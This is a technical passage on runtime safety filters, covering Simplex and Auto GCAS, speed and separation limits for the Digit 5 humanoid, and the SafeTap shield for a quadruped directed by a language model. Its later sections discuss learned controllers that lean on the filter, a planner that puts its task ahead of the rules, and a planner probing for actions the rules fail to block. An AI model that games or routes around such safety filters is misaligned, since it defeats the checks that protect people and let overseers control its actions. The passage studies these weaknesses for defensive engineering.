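Auto GCAS follows the Simplex pattern introduced earlier, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The main or "advanced" controller can be as complex as its designers like, because engineers only have to trust the simple backup controller and the decision module, which applies the switching rule. In a crewed F-16, the pilot fills the role of the untrusted advanced controller. The standards body ASTM International has turned the pattern into a standard practice for aircraft, F3269, which covers using run-time assurance to bound the behaviour of complex functions.

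Switching is safe under one condition. Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller will certainly keep the machine out of harm. The decision module may pass a nominal command only if the machine will still be in R when the next chance to switch comes:

f(x, u, w) ∈ R for every w in W

Here x is the current state, u the nominal command, and f the model that predicts the next state. W contains every disturbance the designers allow for, such as gusts of wind. The robot that braked half a metre from a wall followed the same rule, but without accounting for disturbances.

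R is usually smaller than the safe set because it depends on one particular fallback. For Auto GCAS, a spot where a straight pull-up would hit a ridge is outside R, even though a skilled pilot might escape from it along a valley. A better fallback enlarges R, so the advanced controller can run longer without interruption. Simplex hands over control completely, while some filters only adjust the command.

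The machine also needs a rule for switching back. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) builds one into a programming framework for robots. Its decision module returns control only after the simple controller has brought the robot into a smaller region well inside the safe one. Otherwise the two controllers could alternate rapidly at the boundary.

Desai and colleagues illustrate the framework with a drone patrolling a city. Its off-the-shelf flight controller worked well for most of a mission, but at high speed it overshot and followed paths that ran into obstacles. They give the drone separate Simplex pairs for planning its route, following the route and monitoring the battery. The fallback in the battery pair is to land. They assume that the obstacles are known and stationary, that there is no wind, and that the drone's position estimate is accurate within set bounds.

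### Proving the backup or checking its plan

Classic Simplex requires engineers to prove in advance that the simple controller works everywhere in R. If the machine's dynamics and limits are linear, standard methods can produce both the controller and the switching rule. Most aircraft and robots are not so convenient. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, therefore dropped the proof about the backup controller and had the machine check each backup plan as it went along:

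1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller writes a whole plan that begins with this command and ends in something the machine can do forever. A car might park at the roadside, and an aircraft might fly in circles.
3. The decision module simulates the plan.
4. If the plan is safe to the end, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan fails, or the simulation takes too long, the machine follows the plan already in storage.

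The stored plan has always passed the check, so neither controller can cause a collision by proposing a bad plan. Mehmood and colleagues prove this, assuming that the initial plan is safe, the decision module is correct and the model is accurate. If the backup controller produced only bad plans, the machine would stay safe but make no progress on its task.

The tests of Black-Box Simplex used simulated F-16s that start around a circle and all fly towards the other side. The backup plans came from neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that was designed for encounters between two aircraft. With three jets, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart, and the required minimum was 1,500. Fifteen jets fell into a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed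 and stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

The check also reduced needless interference. With four jets, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft more than 5,300 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex let them pass 1,600 feet apart, on much more direct paths. A margin of half a foot, as in the fifteen-jet case, is meaningful only in a simulation where the model is exact. For a separate group of seven simulated robots, Mehmood and colleagues added sensor errors or disturbances to the check, and it then took about two milliseconds.

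Checking whole plans for aircraft takes more computing. A laptop simulated one F-16 at about 55 times real time, and the jets chose a new manoeuvre every two seconds. If it simulated fifteen jets in turn, it could cover only about seven seconds of flight for each in the two seconds between manoeuvres. That may be too short to get them all clear of one another, so a real system would probably need faster code or more computers. A check that ran out of time would not cause a crash, but the jets would spend more of the flight on old plans.

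### Moving most of the work to before the drive

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise for a wheeled delivery robot that has to stay within a metre of its path. The robot has several trusted controllers. For each one, the researchers computed in advance the states from which it can recover, with separate results for gentle and sharp bends. This took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop. As the robot drives, the decision module predicts its next state and looks up whether at least one controller could recover from that state on the bends ahead.

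In the experiments, one controller could recover from more states and the other drove faster. The module could begin a recovery with the first and switch to the second once the error had shrunk. Jäger and colleagues then reversed the robot's steering commands to imitate a fault. In 4,000 runs simulated with the equations used in the proof, the robot never strayed more than a metre, even though the module looked only one 50-millisecond step ahead.

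The physical robot did much worse with the same setting. The table combines the results for both controllers on three circular paths.

| Look-ahead | Recoveries | Violations of the one-metre limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 12 | 8 | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 16 | 9 | 1.96 m |
| 0.5 s | 43 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 24 | 0 | 0.58 m |

The equations left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. Looking further ahead compensated by triggering recoveries earlier. But Jäger and colleagues found the right distance by trial, so the last row is a good test result and no longer a proof. They suggest adding the missing effects to the calculation done in advance.

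### Why the slowest check decides

Over 81,749 control steps on the physical robot, the lookup took 0.0281 milliseconds on average, less than a thousandth of the 50-millisecond period. The slowest lookup took 4.13 milliseconds, about 147 times the average.

As with calls to a large model, safety depends on the slowest check. The switching condition depends on the answer arriving before the robot acts on the next command. If it arrives late, either an unchecked command goes to the motors or the motors wait. In this robot, even the slowest check took less than a tenth of the period. But an engineer who looked only at the average might put the same module into a balance controller running at 1,000 Hz. A typical check would take 3% of each step, but the slowest would hold up four steps in a row, perhaps while the robot was falling.

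The slowest check observed may also not be the slowest possible. At 20 steps a second, 81,749 steps are about 68 minutes of driving. If overruns occur independently, going that long without one is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of one about every 23 minutes. Jäger and colleagues call for a formal timing analysis, which would derive an upper limit on the check's running time from the program and the processor instead of from measured run times.

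Black-Box Simplex instead sets a deadline for the check and uses the stored plan whenever the check misses it. The timer and the stored plan must then work every time, but both are far simpler than the check.

### When the pilot is a learned system

Auto GCAS calculates from the jet's motion and the shape of the ground, so it would work just as well with a neural network at the controls. The Air Force already flies AI agents on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. According to MiGFlug's *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells jet flights, an agent evaded a simulated surface-to-air missile in a test over Edwards Air Force Base in early 2026. It turned sharply, accelerated and descended while two pilots sat with their hands off the stick. The test is evidence of the agent's skill, but a test of a safety filter would need the agent to make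 a mistake that the filter then had to correct.

Jäger and colleagues also let a neural network trained to imitate a human driver control their small delivery robot. In three runs on an urban track, the trusted controllers took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most, and the robot stayed within 42 centimetres of its path. The results are encouraging, though three runs are few and the network was already fairly competent.

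A learned pilot may trigger the filter far more often than a person does, even though it does not black out. Auto GCAS made fifteen saves between 2014 and 2022, or about two a year. If one recovery in 1,000 failed, the fleet would lose an aircraft about every 500 years at that rate. With the same filter, a fleet of 100 learned pilots that each made 200 flights a year and needed a recovery once in 100 flights would lose one about every five years. An agent that trains with the filter switched on might even come to depend on it, since it would not be penalized for diving too low.

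The override also needs rethinking. A human pilot can use it if the map is wrong or the system misbehaves. If a learned pilot had the same switch, the filter would no longer constrain it. Giving the switch to a person on the ground would bring back the delay. Recovery is easier without a person on board because the maneuver no longer has to stay within the limits of a human body. At 9 g, the jet in the earlier example would need about half the height to pull out of its dive.

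Auto GCAS has an unusually favourable problem. Terrain doesn't move, so engineers can map it years before a flight, and the way to avoid it is nearly always to climb. A robot in a kitchen has to deal with moving people and unmapped objects, and stopping may be the wrong response if it is holding a pan of hot oil. Almost all pilots also want to avoid crashing, so an intervention rarely interferes with what they were trying to do. If a learned model were flying the jet and chose the wrong target, Auto GCAS would not correct it, because a jet can attack the wrong building without coming near the terrain.

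## How Digit 5 uses approved limits on speed and distance

A fighter jet about to hit the ground can nearly always climb, and a wheeled delivery robot can brake and stand still. A two-legged robot has no fallback that simple, because its motors have to keep working to hold it upright. Agility Robotics, of Salem, Oregon, makes a humanoid called Digit that carries plastic bins in warehouses and factories. So far, every Digit in use has worked behind a physical barrier. In *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026), published on 15 September, the company presented a version meant to share the floor with workers. It is 1.81 metres tall, weighs 129 kg and can lift 22.7 kg.

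Digit 5 uses cameras and other sensors to watch for people, and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position", according to the announcement quoted in Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026). In Agility's promotional video, the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. An independent onboard safety controller can intervene without a cloud connection, while separate fleet software called Arc assigns work, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026).

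Agility has a commercial reason to remove the barriers. Daniel Diez, its chief business officer, says in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own "10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". Agility plans to give early customers access in the first half of 2027 and start general sales at the end of that year, so there is no record yet of Digit 5 doing ordinary work among people.

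### Why cutting the power is dangerous

Most industrial machines are safe once they have no power. Engineers distinguish three kinds of stop. A Category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A Category 1 stop keeps the motors powered until the machine has come to a controlled halt, then cuts the power. A Category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

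A Category 0 stop makes a standing humanoid fall, because its joints give way without constant small corrections from the leg motors. If a rigid pole as tall as Digit 5 toppled over, its top would be moving at about 7 m/s when it hit the floor, and it could hit anyone within 1.8 metres. The robot's knees would probably buckle, which would shorten its reach and soften the blow, but the falling robot would still weigh 129 kg.

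Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes a version of this problem in the company's own robots. The third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, and found that the robot would fall if communication with the controller failed. Safety devices commonly shut a machine down when they lose communication, which is right for a saw but creates a falling hazard in a humanoid.

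Later Digits carry the safety controller on board. It is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that can step in if the main software has a bug or makes a bad decision. Agility also added a Category 1 stop, which the robot performs if it loses contact. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors stay on until Digit has come to rest without falling over.

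Unlike a power cut, a controlled stop depends on software to keep the robot balanced until the stop is complete. If the fault is in that software, the stop may fail. A controlled stop also takes time, because a robot in mid-stride has to put its foot down first. The robot should therefore begin a step only if it could still reach a stable pose from the middle of it.

This is presumably why Agility included sitting among the responses. A Digit that has stopped on its feet is still balancing, and a later fault could make it fall on someone who has since walked up to it. Once it is low and well supported, the power can go off without the robot falling far. But sitting takes longer than stopping, and the robot has to get up again before it can work.

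### The protective distance

The safety controller also needs a rule for when to respond. An action envelope is a set of pre-approved limits on speed, force, distance or place within which a robot may act without asking anyone. Industrial robotics has a well-established envelope for distance, called speed and separation monitoring. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set it out in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work near people. ISO's 2025 revision of its main industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, moved the method's formula into a normative annex, which a manufacturer must follow to claim compliance. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the revision also ties the method more explicitly to functional safety, the requirement that safety controls work reliably.

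Under this rule, the gap between a person and any moving, hazardous part of the robot must never fall below the protective distance S_p:

S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_h | Speed of the person towards the robot | 1.6 m/s |
| v_r | Speed of the robot towards the person | 1 m/s |
| T_r | Reaction time, from sensing the person to the start of braking | 0.1 s |
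| T_s | Time the robot then needs to stop | 0.3 s |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a hand or arm can reach into the sensors' field before they detect it | 0.2 m together with Z_d and Z_r |
| Z_d | Uncertainty about the person's position | |
| Z_r | Uncertainty about the robot's position | |

*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) explains that 1.6 m/s is the speed to assume for a person when nothing measures how fast people are moving. At that speed, a person walks 0.64 m in the 0.4 seconds the robot takes to stop. The robot travels 0.1 m before it starts braking and another 0.15 m while it brakes. Adding 0.2 m of allowances gives a protective distance of 1.09 m.

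If the robot had to send each picture to a large model that takes a second to answer, the protective distance would rise to 3.43 m. The person would walk 2.08 m before the robot stopped, and the robot would travel 1 m before it began to brake. Each second of reaction time adds 2.6 m to the protective distance because the person and the robot are moving towards each other. The circle of floor that people have to stay out of would grow from under 4 square metres to 37. If Diez's "10-by-20" is in feet, the larger circle would cover about twice the floor area of the enclosures that Agility wants to get rid of.

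*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that the reaction time in the formula has to include the software's worst-case running time. If a person detector usually takes 50 milliseconds but sometimes takes 400, the formula has to use 400, which in this example adds 0.9 m to the required separation distance.

### From a distance to a speed limit

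A robot can apply the formula as a fixed boundary, worked out once for its top speed, or recalculate the distance as it moves. A fixed boundary is easier to check but wasteful, since a slow robot needs far less room than a fast one. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) turns the formula round to obtain the highest speed at which the robot may approach a person who is a distance S away:

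v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT_r − v_h

Here a is the robot's braking deceleration, and C stands for all the allowances together. Braking from 1 m/s in 0.3 seconds corresponds to 3.33 m/s², which gives these limits:

| Distance to the person | Speed limit with 0.1 s reaction | Speed limit with 1 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.23 m/s | Stop |
| 1 m | 0.90 m/s | Stop |
| 2 m | 1.90 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
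| 3 m | 2.69 m/s | 0.75 m/s |

The calculation requires one square root, so even a modest processor can repeat it at every control step. With a one-second reaction time, the robot would have to stand still whenever anyone was within 1.8 m.

These numbers are illustrative and not specific to Digit 5. 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, says only that the safety controller starts a graded protective response as soon as it detects a person within a dangerous range. That fits the same general scheme, in which a robot can try a milder response, such as walking around someone, before it stops.

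The rule is stricter near corners. A robot's sensors cannot detect a person behind a shelf, so the robot has to use the distance to the nearest place where somebody might appear. If a worker could step out 0.8 m ahead, the robot in the example has to be moving at 0.65 m/s or less before it has seen anyone. The scene in Agility's video is therefore a harder case than a meeting in an open aisle, and a filter that only reacts to people already in view would handle it badly.

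The size of the load also matters. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* includes the tool and whatever is attached to it in the space to keep clear. A humanoid carrying a long carton therefore has to measure its distance to people from the end of the carton, and its safety controller needs information that the carton is there.

The formula also depends on an assumption about how fast people approach. If someone ran at 3 m/s towards the robot in the example, the protective distance would need to be 1.65 m, so a robot that allowed only 1.09 m might still be moving when they met. Designers sometimes assume a lower speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses 0.8 m/s because its workspace is small, and calculates a distance of about 0.35 m for a robot arm. At 1.6 m/s, the same arm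 would need 0.53 m. The shorter distance may be reasonable for a seated worker reaching for a part, but it would not suit a warehouse aisle.

### What the formula leaves out for a humanoid

Engineers developed the rule around industrial arms, which are usually bolted down and stay in place once they stop. A humanoid can fall on a person 1.09 m away, even though that person is beyond its braking distance. Claims Journal calls legged humanoids less predictable than comparable wheeled robots and a bigger risk near people.

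Legs also increase the time and distance a robot needs to stop. If a humanoid needed one second and half a metre to finish its step and settle, the protective distance would be 2.56 m with the other numbers unchanged, even though the controller still reacted within a tenth of a second. Better legs or a slower walk near people would help such a robot more than faster computing, which would hardly reduce the distance.

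A forthcoming standard, ISO 25785-1, will address falls by "dynamically stable" industrial mobile robots, which stay upright only by balancing. In July 2025, Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) reported that the proposal had been accepted for review and that its backers expected to finish within four years, by 2029 at the latest. Shortly before launching Digit 5, Agility wrote that the standard was still being developed, along with an American technical report on the same kind of robot. Digit 5 may well go on general sale before the standard is finished.

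Other safety standards are delayed too. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards are adapting more slowly than the technology. The EU's Machinery Regulation will also replace the Machinery Directive in early 2027, around when the first customers are due to receive the robot.

Agility's staff are helping to write ISO 25785-1 and lead some of the work. The company's experience is valuable because it has seen more humanoids at work in real warehouses than most. It also has an interest in requirements that its own robot can meet. Agility responds that an industry-wide standard draws on more viewpoints than one company's private rules would. That is true, but most of those viewpoints come from people who sell robots.

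### What certifiers test and what makers claim

Detecting people is the part of Digit 5's safety system that depends most on machine learning. The robot runs its detection software on IGX Thor, a computer from NVIDIA. On 22 June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, which combines IGX Thor with safety software and an inspection laboratory. Agility is the first company to build parts of Halos into a robot.

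The US ANSI National Accreditation Board has accredited the laboratory, which prepares companies for certification by outside bodies such as TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions but does not issue the final certificate. NVIDIA and Agility plan to check Digit's safety software, AI components and protection against hacking there. They name IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, two standards on the reliability of safety controls, and ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions. A certificate for the computer alone would not show whether the robot built around it stops in time.

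Halos also includes a design that uses cameras mounted outside the robot to extend its view. These cameras could show it the worker behind the shelf, but the robot would again depend on a connection. If a camera's feed stopped, the robot would have to slow down, because a person might be in the area that camera covers.

ISO 13849 grades a safety function by how often it may fail dangerously. Automation World reports that the safety PLC in the existing Digit provides functions at performance level d, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours, which is too few to confirm such a low rate. Even if no dangerous failures occurred in that time, the record would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one per 22,000 hours, which is about 46 times the level d limit. The robots also worked behind barriers,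 so those hours provide little evidence about what happens when they encounter people.

Certifiers therefore rely on analysis. They examine how each component can fail, whether a second channel would detect the failure, and how quickly the machine responds to a fault introduced on purpose. This method suits switches and processors, whose failure rates engineers know fairly well. But a neural network can miss a worker crouching beside a pallet even when every component is working correctly.

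The detector has to be very reliable. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 150 robots in a warehouse each come close to a person 20 times a day, making 3,000 encounters a day. A detector that missed one person in a thousand would miss three a day. To miss fewer than one a year, it would have to miss fewer than one person in about 1.1 million encounters. If poor light or a pallet hides someone in one picture, it will probably hide them in the next, so looking again a moment later is of limited help. Not every miss would cause an injury, since people also watch where they are going.

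Agility seems to accept that this has to be measured. It lists two principles for AI in safety functions: quantified performance, including detection of the AI's own failures, and monitoring after deployment for conditions the developers did not foresee. Damion Shelton, the company's co-founder, told a US Senate subcommittee in March that "as an industry, we owe the general public a solid safety argument," and he wanted it backed by data (Shelton, 2026, *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness*).

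Agility's marketing has been less careful. In an interview for McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, before the new robot appeared, the company said of working safely near people, "It's a hard problem to solve, but we have solved it." In November 2026, MoveTheNeedle.news still described the same ability as a development objective for Digit 5. The launch shows that Agility has designed a sensible set of responses, but not whether the robot detects people reliably enough to use them. Settling that would require detection rates in cluttered, badly lit places and worst-case stopping distances under load.

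### Limits that hold for any task

Like Auto GCAS, an envelope of speed and distance limits works the same way no matter what is in command, so it suits a robot whose goals come from a language model. If the planner sends Digit down the wrong aisle at full speed, the robot still slows down for people in that aisle.

This works only if the planner cannot change the limits or switch off the detector. Shelton told the senators that security researchers had found a flaw in a Chinese humanoid that lets someone take it over remotely. If the safety controller were properly separate, an intruder who took over the planner could misuse such a robot only within its approved limits.

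The envelope will also intervene far more often than Auto GCAS, which has saved about two aircraft a year, because workers may walk past a warehouse robot dozens of times in a shift. If Digit sat down each time, its owner would soon want smaller margins, so the milder responses matter for safety as well as productivity. A fallback used that often also has to be harmless whenever it begins, even if Digit is holding a heavy bin over its head or has the bin half on a conveyor.

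Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, warns that stopping a physical action midway can create new risks, and wants engineers to approve ways of ending each action in advance. He suggests testing these by withdrawing the robot's permission at random points and comparing what it does with the approved plan. This test suits Digit because a demonstration of the robot walking empty-handed would miss the awkward cases. An approved plan can still cause harm, as when the Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while carrying out a fallback its makers had approved.

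Speed and separation monitoring keeps a moving robot from touching anyone, so a robot that follows it cannot take a box out of a worker's hands. Such close cooperation needs a different envelope, and ISO 10218 also provides for contact within limits on force and pressure, with guidance on measuring both. A light, slow-moving arm can meet these limits, but doing so would be much harder for a humanoid heavier than most people, especially if it lost its balance during the handover.

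Gill-Lakhowal also notes that a safe action may still be unauthorized. For example, Digit could keep its distance from everyone in the building and still stack solvents next to a heater or block a fire exit with bins.

Engineers can add forbidden places to an envelope, which would keep the fire exit clear. Rules about the order of events are harder to express in an envelope. For example, "Stay out of the loading bay until the forklift has left" depends on what has already happened, which a table of speeds and distances does not record.

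## How SafeTap shields a quadruped directed by a language model

Rules about the order of events, like the forklift rule, require a safety filter with a memory, such as a shield. Engineers write the rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time, and a program converts them into a state machine that checks every command.

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, introduced shields for computer hardware, where a design may be too complex to verify even though only a few rules are critical. In one example, a traffic-light controller manages the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may use car sensors, the time of day and even the weather, but the shield enforces only three rules. The roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and there must be a red phase before green passes from one road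 to the other. Without the red-phase rule, the shield needs only three logic gates, because the other two rules depend only on the present moment. The red-phase rule also depends on which road had green before, and adding it brings the circuit to 41 gates and five memory cells.

### Solving the game before the robot moves

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted shields to agents that learn by trial and error. The construction has four steps:

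1. Engineers write the rules and a coarse model of the surroundings, which lists the sensor readings that can follow each action.
2. A program combines the two into a game. In each turn the environment picks a reading and the robot then picks an action. The environment is an opponent that may make any move the model allows, and the robot loses if it ever breaks a rule.
3. The program works backwards from the lost positions. It marks every state from which the environment can force a loss whatever the robot does, and repeats this until it finds no more.
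4. The unmarked states form the "winning region", the game's version of the safe set. For each of them, the program stores the actions that keep the robot inside.

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the backward search takes time proportional to the size of the game. At runtime the shield only has to look up the current state.

### A shield small enough to build by hand

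Suppose a walking robot detects either dry ground or ice at each step, and then goes slow or fast. It has two rules:

- **Ice rule:** on ice, go slow. G(ice → slow)
- **Gait rule:** after speeding up, stay fast for at least two steps, because abandoning a new gait halfway makes the robot stumble. G((slow ∧ X fast) → XX fast)

G means "at every step", X "at the next step" and XX "at the step after that". Only the gait rule needs memory.

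The robot is walking slowly on dry ground when its planner asks it to go fast. Going fast would break neither rule at that moment. But if the next step is icy, the ice rule will require the robot to go slow and the gait rule will require it to go fast, so it will have no permitted action. The shield must therefore refuse the request now.

If ice can appear at any step, the shield never lets this robot speed up, even if ice is extremely rare. An assumption about the ground restores some freedom. If every dry stretch lasts at least two steps, the solution is:

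| What the shield remembers | Allowed on dry ground | Allowed on ice |
|---|---|---|
| Last step slow, on ice | Slow or fast | Slow |
| Last step slow, on dry ground | Slow | Slow |
| One fast step so far | Fast | Nothing, but the assumption rules this out |
| Two or more fast steps so far | Slow or fast | Slow |

The shield lets the robot speed up only on the first dry step after ice, when a second dry step is certain to follow. One step later, it blocks the same request, even though the ground is still dry. If the robot meets a dry patch only one step long, it could end up in the state with no permitted action. Könighofer and colleagues advise defining a fallback, such as braking or landing, for states outside the winning region.

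Alshiekh and colleagues describe a similar case with a 100-litre water tank. Its valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, and up to two litres a second flow in while the valve is open. The shield blocks any command to open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because another six litres could flow in before the valve is allowed to close. The game for this tank has 602 states, and building the shield took less than a second.

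Some sets of rules are impossible to guarantee, because the environment can always force a violation. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to verify in advance that a shield will always have a safe action available, including under rules that need memory.

Planning for the worst case also makes shields cautious. Könighofer and colleagues describe shields that limit the probability of harm instead. In one simulation, a drone had to deliver a package among buildings while wind sometimes pushed it off course. A shield that allowed no risk sent it the long way round a building. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk of a crash within the next 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, and the drone learned the task faster.

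The drawback is that such a shield evaluates each step separately. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, a risky action fails 10% of the time, and the chance of failure over four steps must not exceed 10%. The shield allows the action every time because the robot could always behave safely afterwards, but a robot that takes it four times in a row has a 34% chance of failure.

### From an instruction to 17 bits

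Rodríguez and Sánchez (2026), in *SafeTap*, placed a shield between a language model and a simulated quadruped, or four-legged robot. The model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, serves as translator, turning each instruction into an action, and as explainer, describing the shield's corrections in words. It can also serve as planner, writing the instructions in place of a person. It has no access to the formal rules in any of these roles.

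Each action consists of 17 bits:

| Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4 | Which feet touch the ground now |
| 4 | Which feet touch the ground next |
| 2 | Gait: walk, trot, pace or gallop |
| 4 | Speed level, from 0 to 15 |
| 1 | Turn left or right |
| 1 | Crouch |
| 1 | Jump |

Another 20 bits describe the surroundings: the terrain (flat, rocky, slippery or soft), slope, distance to obstacles, wind, battery charge and whether something has disturbed the robot. The example rules limit speed to level 3 on slippery ground, forbid galloping on slopes above 8 and forbid jumping when the battery is below 2. They also require a speed above 10 to be followed by one of 5 or less.

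The 37 bits allow about 137 billion combinations at each step, far too many to consider one by one. SafeTap builds on a method from *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) that groups numbers by the conditions they satisfy. For the galloping rule, slopes of 9 and 15 are equivalent, so the game only has to distinguish steep from not steep. When an action needs correcting, a solver turns the game's answer back into numbers and can pick the permitted value closest to the original. If the translator proposed speed 12 on slippery ground, the closest permitted speed would be 3.

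In an example from SafeTap, the instruction is to gallop forward quickly, but the ground is slippery. The shield switches the robot to a trot at moderate speed, and the explainer gives the user the reason.

### The results

Rodríguez and Sánchez simulated four robots: a light indoor model, a standard research model, one for heavy loads and one for rough terrain. Each robot went through 120 scenarios of 20 seconds (1,000 steps at 50 Hz). Each scenario had about 50 terrain changes, along with random obstacles and disturbances.

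| Source of the instructions | Violations without the shield | Violations with it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 495 | 0 |
| Planner | 560 | 0 |
| Planner that receives explanations of corrections | 356 | 0 |

Each row covers two hours and 40 minutes of simulated walking. Without the shield, a robot under human instruction broke a rule about every 19 seconds on average. The rough-terrain robot broke rules about twice as often as the indoor one.

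A check took 0.095 milliseconds on average, about a two-hundredth of the 20-millisecond control step. Rodríguez and Sánchez do not report the slowest check. If it exceeded the average by as much as the slowest check did on the delivery robot described earlier, it would take 14 milliseconds, which would fit within a control step but leave little time for anything else.

The translator's reported time is harder to understand. Rodríguez and Sánchez give an average of 3.58 milliseconds per step, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs in a data centre, and the network delay alone would normally be longer than that. The paper does not explain the figure, but they may have reused stored translations or averaged the time for each call over many steps. For instance, a one-second call every 280 steps averages 3.6 milliseconds per step. The robot would then follow each instruction for more than five seconds while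 the terrain changed every 0.4 seconds, and it would depend heavily on the shield to adapt old instructions to new ground. The shield's own speed is unaffected because its check does not use a language model.

### What zero violations means

The zeros follow from the method, because a shielded robot cannot break the written rules if the program solves the game correctly and the simulator stays within the assumptions. One example assumption is that the slope changes by at most two levels per step, and the simulator generates its slopes under the same limit. The zeros are therefore mainly evidence that the software works as designed.

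Counting falls would better indicate whether the rules are right. In a separate test with odd instructions, Rodríguez and Sánchez recorded 104 "instability events" without the shield, but they don't report how many occurred with it.

Like other safety filters, the shield depends on correct perception. In SafeTap, the terrain label is always right because the simulator supplies it. If a quarter of the ground under a real robot were slippery and the camera software mistook 1% of that ground for flat, the shield would fail to apply the slippery-ground limit on about 1,200 steps out of 480,000, the number in each row of the table. Its log would still show no violations. Rodríguez and Sánchez name uncertainty in perception as a next step and are also working on a physical robot.

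### The loss of speed

The odd instructions included "Show us how nervous you are". The translator always produced a valid action, but without the shield 123 violations occurred in 160 scenarios. The shield prevented all of them, and average speed fell 35%, from 10.95 to 7.08. Part of that slowdown is desirable, because the rules are meant to slow the robots on ice. The paper does not report how often the robots completed a task, so it is hard to judge how much the shield hinders them in practice.

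The corrections alone do not seem to explain the drop in average speed. The shield changed about 7% of the actions. If speed is measured on the scale from 0 to 15, changing that many commands from full speed to a standstill would lower the average by only about 1, but it fell by almost 4. Perhaps the simulated robot needs time to regain speed after each correction.

The shield also corrected about 11,300 steps, roughly 92 for every violation in the unshielded runs. One bad instruction may count as a single violation but require corrections for a second or two, until the next instruction arrives. The shield may also be too strict. Rodríguez and colleagues warn that a shield built from a single winning strategy can replace harmless actions because they differ from what that strategy would have done. A shield built from the whole winning region interferes less but takes longer to compute. SafeTap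 stores its shield in a format meant for a single controller, so some of its corrections may have been unnecessary.

### When the planner has goals of its own

The planner broke 13% more rules than the human instructions did. Rodríguez and Sánchez attribute this to the planner's pursuit of goals, which sometimes put finishing a task ahead of stability. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is modest. The increase appeared on all four robots, at 11% to 16%, but overall it is only about two standard errors if the violations were independent. Rodríguez and Sánchez also do not say whether the person and the planner had the same tasks.

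Feeding explanations back to the planner had a larger effect. After each correction, the explainer sent the planner a description of what the shield had changed and why, and total violations in the unshielded runs fell from 560 to 356. In a separate test with episodes ten times longer, unsafe proposals that repeated an earlier mistake fell from 168 to 69 (59%).

The planner may simply have lacked information. Its input did not include the rules, and it was unlikely to infer that the limit on slippery ground was level 3. The explainer received the rule behind each correction, so its feedback gave the planner the rules one at a time. A useful test would be to give a planner all the rules in plain language at the start. If it made as few unsafe proposals as the planner with feedback, most of the original violations probably occurred because the planner lacked the rules. If it kept breaking them,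 the explanation based on goals would be more convincing.

The shield has to stay on in either case, since 69 repeated proposals remained. Alshiekh and colleagues reach the same conclusion for agents that learn by trial and error. Penalizing an agent for each action the shield corrects teaches it to avoid those actions, but does not guarantee that it will stop proposing them. If the agent instead gets the reward earned by the shield's replacement action, training does not discourage it from proposing the original one.

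A planner may also learn from feedback which actions the rules fail to block. SafeTap's example rules block jumping only when the battery is low, so a planner that is forbidden to run across ice could try to jump across it. The experiments do not test for this.

An explanation written by a language model can also be wrong. The shield would still enforce the rules, but the explanation would mislead the planner. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this risk by deriving small decision trees from the shield itself. The trees show which actions are allowed and why the others are unsafe.

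### How the computation grows

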